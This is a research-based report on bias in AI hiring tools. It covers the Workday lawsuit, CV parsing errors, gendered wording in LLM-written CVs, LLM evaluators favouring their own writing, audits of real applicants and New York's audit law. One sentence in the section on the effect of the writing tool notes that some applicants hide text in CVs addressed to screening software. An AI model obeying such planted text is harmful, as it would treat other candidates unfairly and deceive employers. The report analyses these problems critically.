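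Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the law covers employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional task such as rejecting candidates. At the hearing she had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor knowingly selling a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that scenario.

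Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The proxies are therefore less central to the case, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the software worked out Mobley's race from his college. They only have to prove that a practice for which Workday is responsible caused unequal results. Workday has said publicly that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", as quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). This is a stronger defence against a claim of intent than against a claim about results, because a degree from Morehouse is both a job qualification and a proxy for race.

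In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar, so the ruling did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees.

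In the same March ruling, Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer, because the complaint didn't explain how the software could have disadvantaged her. The plaintiff then added that the software may pick up signs such as employment gaps, a history of medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin let the revised claim proceed in June 2026, but did not rule that gaps are unlawful proxies. Lawyers on Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out that Workday had objected only to the late addition of the theory, not to whether it was sufficient.

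Lin also let the California-law claims proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday builds and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify their case against Workday as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, now more than 15,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that for the great majority of the group, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. The features come from two companies, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

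Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people join a lawsuit about rejections after being rejected, so their accounts will look alike wherever they applied. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the features on and off.

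Nobody has published that comparison, and the data may not allow it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company don't include applicants' ages. If those data include CVs, graduation years could give a rough estimate of age. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software treated any applicant unlawfully.

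## Do layout and writing style still affect the score?

A CV with no clue to the candidate's sex, ethnicity or age can still gain or lose marks for its layout and wording. Layout can damage the text during parsing, so the evaluator never receives some of the qualifications, or the evaluator can react to the look of the page. Wording has become a bigger problem now that candidates use LLMs to write CVs and employers use LLMs to judge them.

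### When the parser scrambles a page

A PDF records where each piece of text goes on the page but often not the reading order, so the parser has to work that out. Columns make this difficult. If An Pham, the invented data analyst, lists her skills in a narrow column to the left of her work history, a simple parser might read straight across both columns.

| Left column | Right column | Parser's output |
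|---|---|---|
| Python | Data analyst, Northgate Housing | Python Data analyst, Northgate Housing |
| SQL | 2021 to now | SQL 2021 to now |
| Vietnamese | Reporting analyst, Airedale Water | Vietnamese Reporting analyst, Airedale Water |
| | 2015 to 2018 | 2015 to 2018 |

The evaluator would then see the job title "Vietnamese reporting analyst", which makes a language skill look like a nationality. Removing the languages field wouldn't help because the word is now part of a job title. The dates of her current job now follow "SQL", so software that adds up years of experience could leave that job out. An LLM may be able to untangle such text, but a parser with fixed rules often can't.

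Other designs make the parser lose content altogether. If she rates her Python with four dots out of five, the parser may keep "Python" and drop the dots. A scanned CV is a picture of text, so the parser gets nothing from it without optical character recognition, which misreads some characters. Decorative headings can also prevent redaction. If she spaces out the letters of her surname, the parser may output "P H A M", and a search for "Pham" won't find it.

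The hand-off can also introduce format errors. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* tested AI-written German CVs and required models to return each one as labelled fields in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Some models, mostly Gemini and the open Qwen models, returned faulty JSON that the researchers had to repair. GPT-4o-mini made no such errors. A pipeline without a repair step could lose a candidate's CV, whatever the CV's original layout.

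The German study also cites a 2022 audit by Rhea and colleagues of two tools that predict personality from CVs. One of them, Crystal, often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. This may not hold for current CV screening, because predicting personality is a different task from matching a CV to a job, and the audit predates the use of current LLMs for scoring.

An employer can check its own system by saving one CV in several layouts and comparing what the parser passes to the evaluator for each. If the outputs differ, layout is changing what the evaluator receives. If they are identical and the evaluator receives nothing else, layout can't affect the score, just as a fully deleted name can't.

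A page's appearance can affect the score only if the evaluator receives the page itself. Some LLMs accept PDF pages as images, so they can process fonts, colours and any photograph. A photograph may reveal the candidate's sex, ethnicity and approximate age even after software has redacted the text. Sending only plain text prevents this but preserves the wording.

### Gendered words in AI-written CVs

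Keita and colleagues planted gendered descriptions in their test CVs, but LLMs also produce gendered wording without being asked. The German study measured how much of this wording survives anonymisation. The researchers took 30 real profiles from a job-matching company, with no names, ages or employers, and paired each with 40 names, half men's and half women's, half German and half Turkish. Each model wrote 1,200 CVs, one for each pairing, so only the name it was given varied between versions of the same profile.

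The researchers deleted names and personal details, then neutralised gendered job titles. *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (a male and a female specialist) became one combined form. They then trained a simple word-counting program to tell whether the models had written each CV for a man or a woman. It was right for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's CVs, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of the mid-sized Qwen model's, compared with 50% for guessing.

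Most of this came from a few words. German also has a gender-neutral word for a specialist, *Fachkraft*, and all three models used it more for women. GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* more for men, so the title still suggested a man after the researchers merged those two forms. Gemini's CVs for men more often contained *Profi*, short for "professional". A redaction tool could merge these synonyms too, but its developer would have to know which words each model uses more for one sex, and these may differ in a new model.

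The CVs contained almost no trace of ethnicity, which the program identified with 50.0% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and 52.1% for Gemini. Men's and women's CVs did not differ consistently in their use of words usually associated with assertiveness and warmth, so a tool that looked only for words like "decisive" and "caring" would have missed the gender signal.

The researchers instructed the models to make realistic assumptions where a profile lacked details. This gave the models more freedom to vary the CV with the name than a full career history would have, so the leak may be smaller in practice. The researchers also didn't pass the CVs to an evaluator, so the results show that a candidate's sex can be recovered from a CV but don't show unequal treatment. They suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when they ask an LLM to write a CV. This is sound advice because,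 without a name, the model has less information about the applicant's sex that could affect its wording.

### From gendered wording to scores and pay

A November 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) followed AI-written CVs through to an assessment. The experiments tested both writing and assessment because many websites now write CVs for job seekers while others screen them for employers, according to the registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024).

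*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, to write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 for each model and occupation. The researchers changed the candidate's sex and kept the other conditions the same. The women's CVs put more stress on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

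After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a program using only the remaining words identified the assigned sex with 81% accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that this figure applies to the experimental texts and doesn't measure how accurately an employer could identify the sex of real applicants. The models that wrote the texts had been given each candidate's sex. Differences in content were smaller when the models also had detailed information about education and experience, so a well-documented career leaves less room for stereotypes.

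The models then assessed the candidates. Men and women scored almost the same on average across all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same margin where they hold more than 80%.

In a simulation of shortlisting, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen in the occupations with fewer than 10% women. How serious this gap is depends on how many candidates pass. The impact ratio is 0.90 if 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, but 0.52 if only 10% of men and 5.2% of women pass.

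Pay recommendations did not balance out in the same way. When the prompt stated the candidate's sex, the models recommended on average 1.6% less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the pay gap between men and women is especially large. When names indicated sex instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

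The models could score the same CV differently when the researchers changed only the stated sex, and the words that the models had chosen for women and men also affected the results. As with Keita and colleagues' planted descriptions, the effect of the wording would remain after the CV was anonymised.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks earlier studies disagreed because the gaps offset each other, so a test that averages over jobs can find none. This may explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, because Rozado's models, choosing between two CVs, favoured women even in male-dominated professions. The PNAS models were newer, wrote the CVs themselves and were given an explicit statement of sex, and any of these differences could matter.

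Carrasco Farré concludes that employers need to audit each occupation, because they hire for particular jobs. Suppose a company uses one model to hire electricians and nurses, and the model lowers female electricians' scores by a few points and raises female nurses' scores by the same amount. The company's overall impact ratio could be close to 1 even though the model scored applicants for both jobs unfairly.

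Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. All the experiments were in English and based on the American labour market, and they don't measure how often employers reject women for this reason.

Researchers can only partly explain where the gendered wording comes from. Guilbeault, a researcher interviewed by Stanford (2025), suggests that models learn stereotypes from human text, such as the idea that men are better at fixing things, and that these stereotypes influence what the models emphasise in a CV. It is hard to trace a particular stereotype to its source because AI companies keep their training methods secret.

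### Do models prefer their own writing?

An LLM's writing style can affect a candidate's chances even if the style gives no information about her. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour CVs they wrote. They took 2,245 CVs from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before LLMs were in wide use. In each CV, they replaced only the summary at the top with one that a model wrote from the rest of the CV, so the jobs, skills and education stayed the same.

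The same model then received the two versions in random order and picked the stronger candidate. To keep length from deciding the result, the researchers told the models to keep the length of their summaries within the middle range of the human ones. The six larger models each chose their own version more than 96% of the time. The preference was weaker in small models, and the smallest, with one billion parameters, chose its own version 48% of the time, close to chance.

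The models might simply have written better summaries, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. They paid 18 people to compare CVs without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B picked their own version even when these readers preferred the human one, but this check used only 30 pairs for each comparison. The other control was a regression on all 2,245 pairs. It took account of measurable features such as sentence length, tone and punctuation, as well as how closely the summary matched the rest of the CV. Its result is a coefficient, β, which the researchers turned into a probability p that the model picks its own summary:

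p = e^β ÷ (1 + e^β)

Self-preference = p − (1 − p)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.709, so p was 94% and the self-preference was 94 − 6 = 88 percentage points. Self-preference ranged from 68 to 88 points across the larger models. Readers can easily mistake these figures for the share of comparisons the model's own version won, which was 84% to 94% after the controls.

The regression can adjust only for the features it includes. The human summaries ran from 3 to 1,216 words, while GPT-4o-mini's ran from 49 to 79. A model that summarises the whole CV may also pick out relevant experience that the candidate forgot to mention at the top. A recruiter could reasonably value that, but sentence length and punctuation don't measure it.

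The models compared their own summaries with human ones and with other models' summaries, but never compared another model's summary with a human one. The experiment therefore can't separate a preference for the model's own writing from a preference for AI writing in general. The comparisons between models suggest that the general preference is at least part of the explanation. GPT-4o picked its own summary over DeepSeek's only 31% of the time, and Llama showed little preference between its own summaries and those of the other two models. DeepSeek favoured its own summaries, but after the controls it chose them only 54% of the time over GPT-4o's and 57% over Llama's.

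Xu and colleagues think the bias arises because models recognise their own text, and cite research in which models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. That makes GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries hard to explain. A candidate who writes her own CV is at a disadvantage whatever the cause. The cause matters more to someone choosing a writing tool, because if models favour AI writing in general, almost any leading LLM would help.

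To estimate the effect on shortlisting, Xu and colleagues took five candidate profiles at a time, each in a human and an AI version, and had a model choose four of the ten CVs for interview. They repeated this 30 times for each occupation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. A model with no preference would choose two CVs of each version on average. They report that candidates who used the evaluator's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, though the paper's introduction gives a range of 15% to 68%. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in the automotive trade and agriculture.

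"More likely" may understate the result, because the chart behind these figures plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If those are shares of the four interview places, a 60-point gap means that AI versions took 3.2 places, four times the 0.8 that human versions took. A 23-point gap means about 2.5 places against 1.5.

The set-up probably also makes the advantage larger than it would be in real hiring. The two versions of each person's CV competed directly and differed only in the summary. Real candidates also differ in experience, and an employer may score each CV alone, in which case a slight preference often changes nothing.

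Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. They instructed the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the CV, and they took a majority vote between the evaluator and two small models with little self-preference. The table shows how often each model would pick its own summary over a human one after the quality controls, calculated from the paper's figures. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

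| Evaluator | No remedy | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 62% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 79% | 67% |

The instruction helped much more than the requests for gender neutrality in the PNAS study, but it didn't remove the preference, and its effect varied a lot between models. The vote could dilute the larger model's good judgements along with its bias, because small models that choose almost at random between a human and an AI summary may judge qualifications badly too.

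### Two commercial platforms

Xu and colleagues tested models directly, whereas the charity Privacy International submitted CVs to two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 (*Humanless Resources?*). Two staff members used free trial accounts to apply for jobs like their own, legal officer and technologist. For each role, they created ten identical listings and applied to each with the same CV.

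Identical CVs got different scores. On Talenteria, which scores candidates out of ten, copies of the legal officer's CV received between 5.5 and 7.23, and copies of the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten legal officer CVs would have failed. When Privacy International set that threshold, the software didn't apply it reliably. It rejected two technologist CVs that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it gave no decision on three of the legal officer CVs.

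The staff then applied with CVs written by ChatGPT, and the scores went up. On Talenteria, the technologist's AI-written CV scored 4.57 nearly every time and never less than 4.4. Its worst score was more than a point above the human-written CV's best, a difference too large to be random variation between runs. On Manatal, eight of the ten human-written technologist CVs scored 28%, while the AI-written one scored 55% and 78%.

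The AI-written CVs were plainly worse documents. One had a bracketed placeholder in place of the degree, and none named an employer or university. They also had minor formatting errors, which evidently didn't lower their scores much.

Keyword matching is the most likely reason. The prompt in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) gave ChatGPT the staff member's previous jobs and the whole job advert, and told it to build the CV from the advert. The human-written CVs only listed education and work. The tests therefore compare tailored and untailored CVs as much as AI and human writing styles. A person who copied phrases from the advert by hand might have gained as much. The sample is also small, because submitting one CV ten times shows how consistent the platform is but not how other CVs would score.

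Talenteria (2026) replied that its system doesn't intentionally favour AI writing, but that a CV tailored to the advert may score higher because it contains more matching terms. The system now uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models instead of the GPT-4 generation, takes more specific criteria from each job description, and lets recruiters override the score. It's uncertain whether these changes reduce the advantage. Scoring against more specific requirements may give proper credit to real experience, or it may reward candidates who repeat the requirements without having met them. Manatal didn't respond.

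Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month. Privacy International objects that if two people apply for the same job, one before an update and one after, they may be scored differently for reasons unrelated to either of them.

### The effect of the tool

Anonymisation doesn't remove these effects, because the choice of writing tool isn't an identifier. The data processing inequality limits only how much a score can reveal about a protected attribute. A hand-off that contains no trace of sex or ethnicity can still reflect which LLM the candidate used, or that she used none, and this can affect the score. Some applicants also hide text in their CVs that addresses the screening software, and a parser may pass it on.

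An audit by sex or ethnicity can also miss an unfair advantage for users of one tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have an LLM write their CVs. The evaluator passes 60% of the LLM-written CVs and 20% of the others. That gives 44 men and 36 women, an impact ratio of 0.82, which is above the four-fifths benchmark. Yet candidates who wrote their own CVs were a third as likely to pass as those who used the LLM. If men and women used the LLM equally often, the ratio would be 1, but candidates who wrote their own CVs would still be at the same disadvantage.

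## Do real applicants from different groups fare equally once CVs are anonymised?

Studies of real applicants are rare because they need employers' data, and in those that exist, hiding applicants' identities did not reliably lead to similar selection rates across groups. Researchers write counterfactual pairs so that both candidates are equally qualified, but real applicants differ in education, experience and the jobs they choose. A tool that treats identical CVs the same can therefore still select one group far more often than another.

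### Ten thousand masked applications

Anzenberg and colleagues took about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024 out of the data behind Eightfold's own bias audit. The candidates had stated their sex, their race or both. After the parser had masked the CVs, nine general-purpose LLMs and Match Score, a model that Eightfold had trained on hiring records, rated each candidate's fit for the job. The researchers then compared the ratings with each candidate's actual outcome, counting an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as success.

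The table shows five of the ten models. AUROC measures how well a model ranks successful candidates above unsuccessful ones. The other columns give the impact ratio of the group that did worst, with the median score as the cut-off.

| Model | AUROC | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
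| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

The lowest racial ratio ranged from 0.640 to 0.957 across models, even though every model received the same masked text about the same people. Differences between the applicants can't explain that range by themselves, so the models must have weighted the text differently.

Some of the low ratios are less alarming than they look. GPT-4o's 0.774 compares the pass rates of Native American applicants (59.3%) and Asian applicants (76.6%). Black applicants passed at 65.9% and White applicants at 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. The 0.774 has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. Taking the lowest of seven racial groups, or of fourteen combinations of race and sex, also tends to select a small group whose pass rate is low by chance. Llama 3.1's lowest racial ratio, however, was 0.667 with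 a margin of error of 0.082, which is clearly below the 0.8 benchmark.

The applications, outcomes and Match Score all come from Eightfold, the researchers' employer, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison. Match Score had an advantage because it was trained on earlier hiring records, while the LLMs got only a prompt. The outcomes record employers' decisions, not job performance. The researchers don't say whether recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when choosing whom to interview. If they did, the test would favour it. Even so, its advantage in accuracy almost disappears at the median cut-off, where its F1 score was 0.753 against 0.749 for GPT-4.1. Its advantage in impact ratios is much larger.

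Match Score's higher racial ratios are more likely to come from how Eightfold trained the model than from its blindness to race and sex, because the LLMs were just as blind and had much lower ratios. Anzenberg and colleagues suggest instead that results are fairest when nobody considers race or sex at any point in hiring. They say the model has safeguards against bias but don't describe them. They also didn't score the unmasked CVs, so they can't say how much masking changed.

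### Teaching applicants in Texas

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* compares masked with unmasked applications. Gaebler and three colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded video interview. Two thirds of these applicants were women and 45% were Black. GPT-3.5 gave each applicant a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5 based on their CV and a transcript of their interview.

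The team masked the applications more thoroughly than most employers would. They removed contact details and other people's names from the CVs by hand. They removed the applicant's name, title and college, the college's location, and any "he" or "she" from both documents. They also masked mentions of a spouse or parenthood, explicit references to ethnic background, and the location of any job held during college. To measure results by group, they judged each applicant's race and sex from the video, but did not give those judgements to the model.

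With unmasked applications, the gaps between groups depended on the pass mark. When only a score of 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With a pass mark of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with 3 the groups had nearly equal pass rates. All these estimates were imprecise. Masking changed some individual ratings but made little difference to the impact ratios.

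One possible reason is that names had little effect to begin with. Changing the names on the same applications to ones from different groups moved hiring rates by only a few percentage points, which would be hard to detect in the ratios of 801 real people. Another possible reason is that masking hid little. In the 2024 paper, a statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the masked text, though somewhat less well than from the original. *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports that when the team later repeated the test with a larger embedding model, masking made almost no difference to the predictions. An applicant's past jobs or dialect can reveal race or sex, and a transcript preserves much more of someone's speech than a CV does. The experiment can't show which explanation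 is right.

Gaebler and colleagues warn against relying on counterfactual pairs to test a system that hides names. Such a test will correctly show that names have no effect, but they say this gives only "limited assurances", because race or sex can still affect the score through details the software left in.

The supplement also extends the comparison of selection rates to eleven models, using unmasked applications. Almost all the models would raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, so an employer that tests only one cut-off may miss a problem.

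### A screening tool that never received a CV

The largest study of real applicants examines a process that removes more information than CV anonymisation does. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. The models received only data on how people played, with no CVs, names, schools or dates.

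For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played its games from how random people in its database played them. If the current employees came mostly from one group, the model could learn to reward habits of play more common in that group. The company tried to remove such bias from each model before using it.

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which would not normally attract attention. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, as American guidelines do, and counted a position as disadvantaging a group only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be chance. By that standard, 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants and 5.3% disadvantaged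 Asian applicants. The positions that disadvantaged each group were often popular, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article on the study from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes the first figure as 26% of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%.

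According to Stanford University (2026), the result surprised the team because the tool ranked people by their performance in games. The gaps don't prove that the models were unfair, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and a game-based tool may behave differently from one that reads CVs. Still, the study shows that removing every name from the input is not enough to prevent large gaps.

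It also shows how shared software can affect one person's chances. The games' results stayed on file for 330 days, so someone who applied to several employers in that time had the same results assessed each time, sometimes by the same model. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have been. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with fewer than 0.1% if the decisions had been independent.

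For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected repeatedly about as often as if each firm had decided independently. Some pymetrics applicants may have been rejected everywhere because they suited none of the jobs they chose. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, each applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But even people who applied widely to related jobs would have needed 25 applications, instead of ten, to bring their chance of being rejected every time below one in a thousand.

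### Why a gap can remain without identifiers

An impact ratio below 0.8 can come from real differences in qualifications, from proxies that survive redaction, or from a score that measures ability more accurately in one group than in another. The ratio alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. In the invented example below, two employers each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and neither employer's software receives any identifiers.

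| | Would do the job well | Of these, pass | Of the others, pass | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1, group A | 60 | 54 | 4 of 40 | 58% |
| Employer 1, group B | 40 | 36 | 6 of 60 | 42% |
| Employer 2, group A | 50 | 45 | 10 of 50 | 55% |
| Employer 2, group B | 50 | 30 | 10 of 50 | 40% |

Group B's impact ratio is 0.72 at the first employer and 0.73 at the second. The first employer's software passes 90% of the good applicants in both groups, and the gap arises because a larger share of group A's applicants are good. At the second employer, the groups are equally able, but the software passes 90% of group A's good applicants and only 60% of group B's. Group B's applicants may hold foreign qualifications or describe the same work in words that the model scores lower.

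Comparing pass rates among good applicants only, a test called equal opportunity, separates the two cases. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that this test doesn't penalise a tool for real differences between groups, as comparing overall pass rates can. But it is hard to know who the good applicants are. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done, and using recruiters' past decisions instead builds any bias in those decisions into the test. Anzenberg and colleagues had such decisions for every applicant but reported only overall pass rates by group.

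Their ratios also pool applicants for many different jobs. If one group applies more often for jobs in which most candidates score well, its overall pass rate will be higher even if the model treats everyone alike within each job. Pooling can also hide a gap, as it did with pymetrics, so a pooled ratio could be better or worse than those for the individual jobs.

### Qualifications and proxies

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) proposes a way to divide a score gap by cause. It estimates how the average score would change if women had men's education and experience but kept their own names, and how it would change if only the names and places differed. The part of the gap due to education and experience may be lawful if the employer can show that the job requires them. The part due to proxies such as names and places is much harder to defend.

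Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the women had the men's qualifications and their CVs were otherwise unchanged, 46% would pass. Qualifications then account for 11 points of the 15-point gap, and proxies for the other four. Perfect anonymisation would remove only those four points, raising the women's pass rate to 39% and the ratio to 0.78. The ratio would still be below the benchmark, even though differences in qualifications would be the only remaining trace of sex.

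Real CVs rarely come with reliable information on applicants' sex and race, so Yu and colleagues created 60,884 artificial ones for five occupations. They drew sex, race, age, education and state from a US Census Bureau survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, and chose names typical of each person's sex, age and race. The CVs keep the name and state. Unlike counterfactual pairs, the artificial applicants differ in qualifications roughly as American workers do.

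The table shows how many points higher men scored than women, on a 100-point scale, when four models rated CVs for accountants. The last column combines every route other than qualifications.

| Model | Total gap | Through education and experience | Through everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

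Llama and Mistral had almost the same total gap, so comparing average scores would not show that deleting names and states would have closed Mistral's gap but left most of Llama's. With GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, deletion would have widened men's lead, because they gave women a small advantage that partly offset men's stronger record on paper. This fits the finding that recent models often favour women's names. The estimates are rough, particularly for Mistral, whose qualification effect could be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.7.

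Yu and colleagues divide the last column into an effect of the name and state and a "direct" effect of sex or race itself. They found direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests without photographs and conclude that removing explicit demographic information is insufficient. The conclusion is probably right, but this evidence is weak. In CVs without photographs, sex can reach the model only through the name, education, experience and state, because the program that wrote the CVs made nothing else depend on sex, so its direct effect should be zero.

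For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated direct effect favoured men by 2.2 points and the estimated name-and-state effect favoured women by 2.6 points. Such large effects in opposite directions suggest that the method struggled to separate sex from first name, which almost always reveals it. The researchers had also sorted first names into a few broad categories, which would leave some of the names' influence counted as direct. Adding the two effects together, as the table does, avoids most of this problem. A photograph does reveal sex directly, and the direct effect grew noticeably in eight of the 20 comparisons where the researchers added one.

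The method also requires someone to decide what counts as a qualification, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is a legal and social judgement. They count every year of experience as a qualification, although an employer that needs five years would struggle to justify extra points for fifteen. Their CVs have fictional schools, no clubs and no unexplained career gaps, so they leave out the details that are hardest to classify.

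### What New York's audit measures

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires yearly bias audits in New York City. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool without an audit and the required notices to candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An independent auditor calculates the impact ratios for each sex and each racial or ethnic group.

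The calculation uses only the tool's results and the applicants' demographic data, so two tools with the same results get the same ratios even if only one of them received names. An employer therefore can't avoid the audit by anonymising CVs. This approach follows the logic of disparate impact, and it lets an auditor detect the effect of a proxy that nobody thought to test for, without knowing how the software works.

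The audit can't explain a gap. The two invented employers above would publish nearly identical ratios, even though only one uses software that overlooks good applicants from group B. Auditors also don't have to compare age groups, so the audit could miss a tool that marks down early graduation years.

A vendor can give the auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data, which would hide gaps like those they found in individual jobs. They recommend calculating the ratios separately for each position.

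The law also does not require an employer to act on a disparity that its audit reveals. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites research that found only 19 published audits in the first six months. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks.

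## Which further measures reduce the remaining proxies, and what do they cost?

An employer that already redacts names can cut more of the CV, pass on narrower information instead of the text, or edit the scoring model. Researchers have often measured how well such steps hide a candidate's sex or ethnicity, but rarely whether the employer then picks worse candidates, so the drawbacks are less certain than the benefits.

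### Cutting more of the CV

The section on languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies is the easiest to drop. When Tan and colleagues removed it from their Singapore CVs, a model could no longer infer sex or ethnicity better than by guessing. The employer has to drop it from every CV, though, because Chen and Xiao's models preferred a CV with a neutral extra section to the same CV without one. If a parser misses the section in some layouts, candidates who used those layouts would have an advantage.

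Removing extracurricular activities from CVs disadvantages people with little paid work experience, such as a school-leaver whose best evidence is her robotics club. The employer can recover some of that evidence by asking every applicant to describe something they have built and their part in it. The answers may still contain proxies, but the employer has asked only for information required for the job.

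Schools and employers are harder to do without. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost by hiding them, using a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees read applications. The tool removes names and contact details before scoring but keeps institutions, which its developers consider relevant. The team changed one detail at a time in 300 invented CVs for one computer science post and rescored them with the same model.

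| Change to the CVs | Average change in score (out of 100) | CVs moving in or out of the top group | Share of the pile a committee must read to find 95% of suitable candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different phone number | 0.49 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Different name (four sets) | 0.57–0.66 | 0–1 | 50.0–50.3% |
| Institutions masked | 0.96 | 2 | 50.0% |

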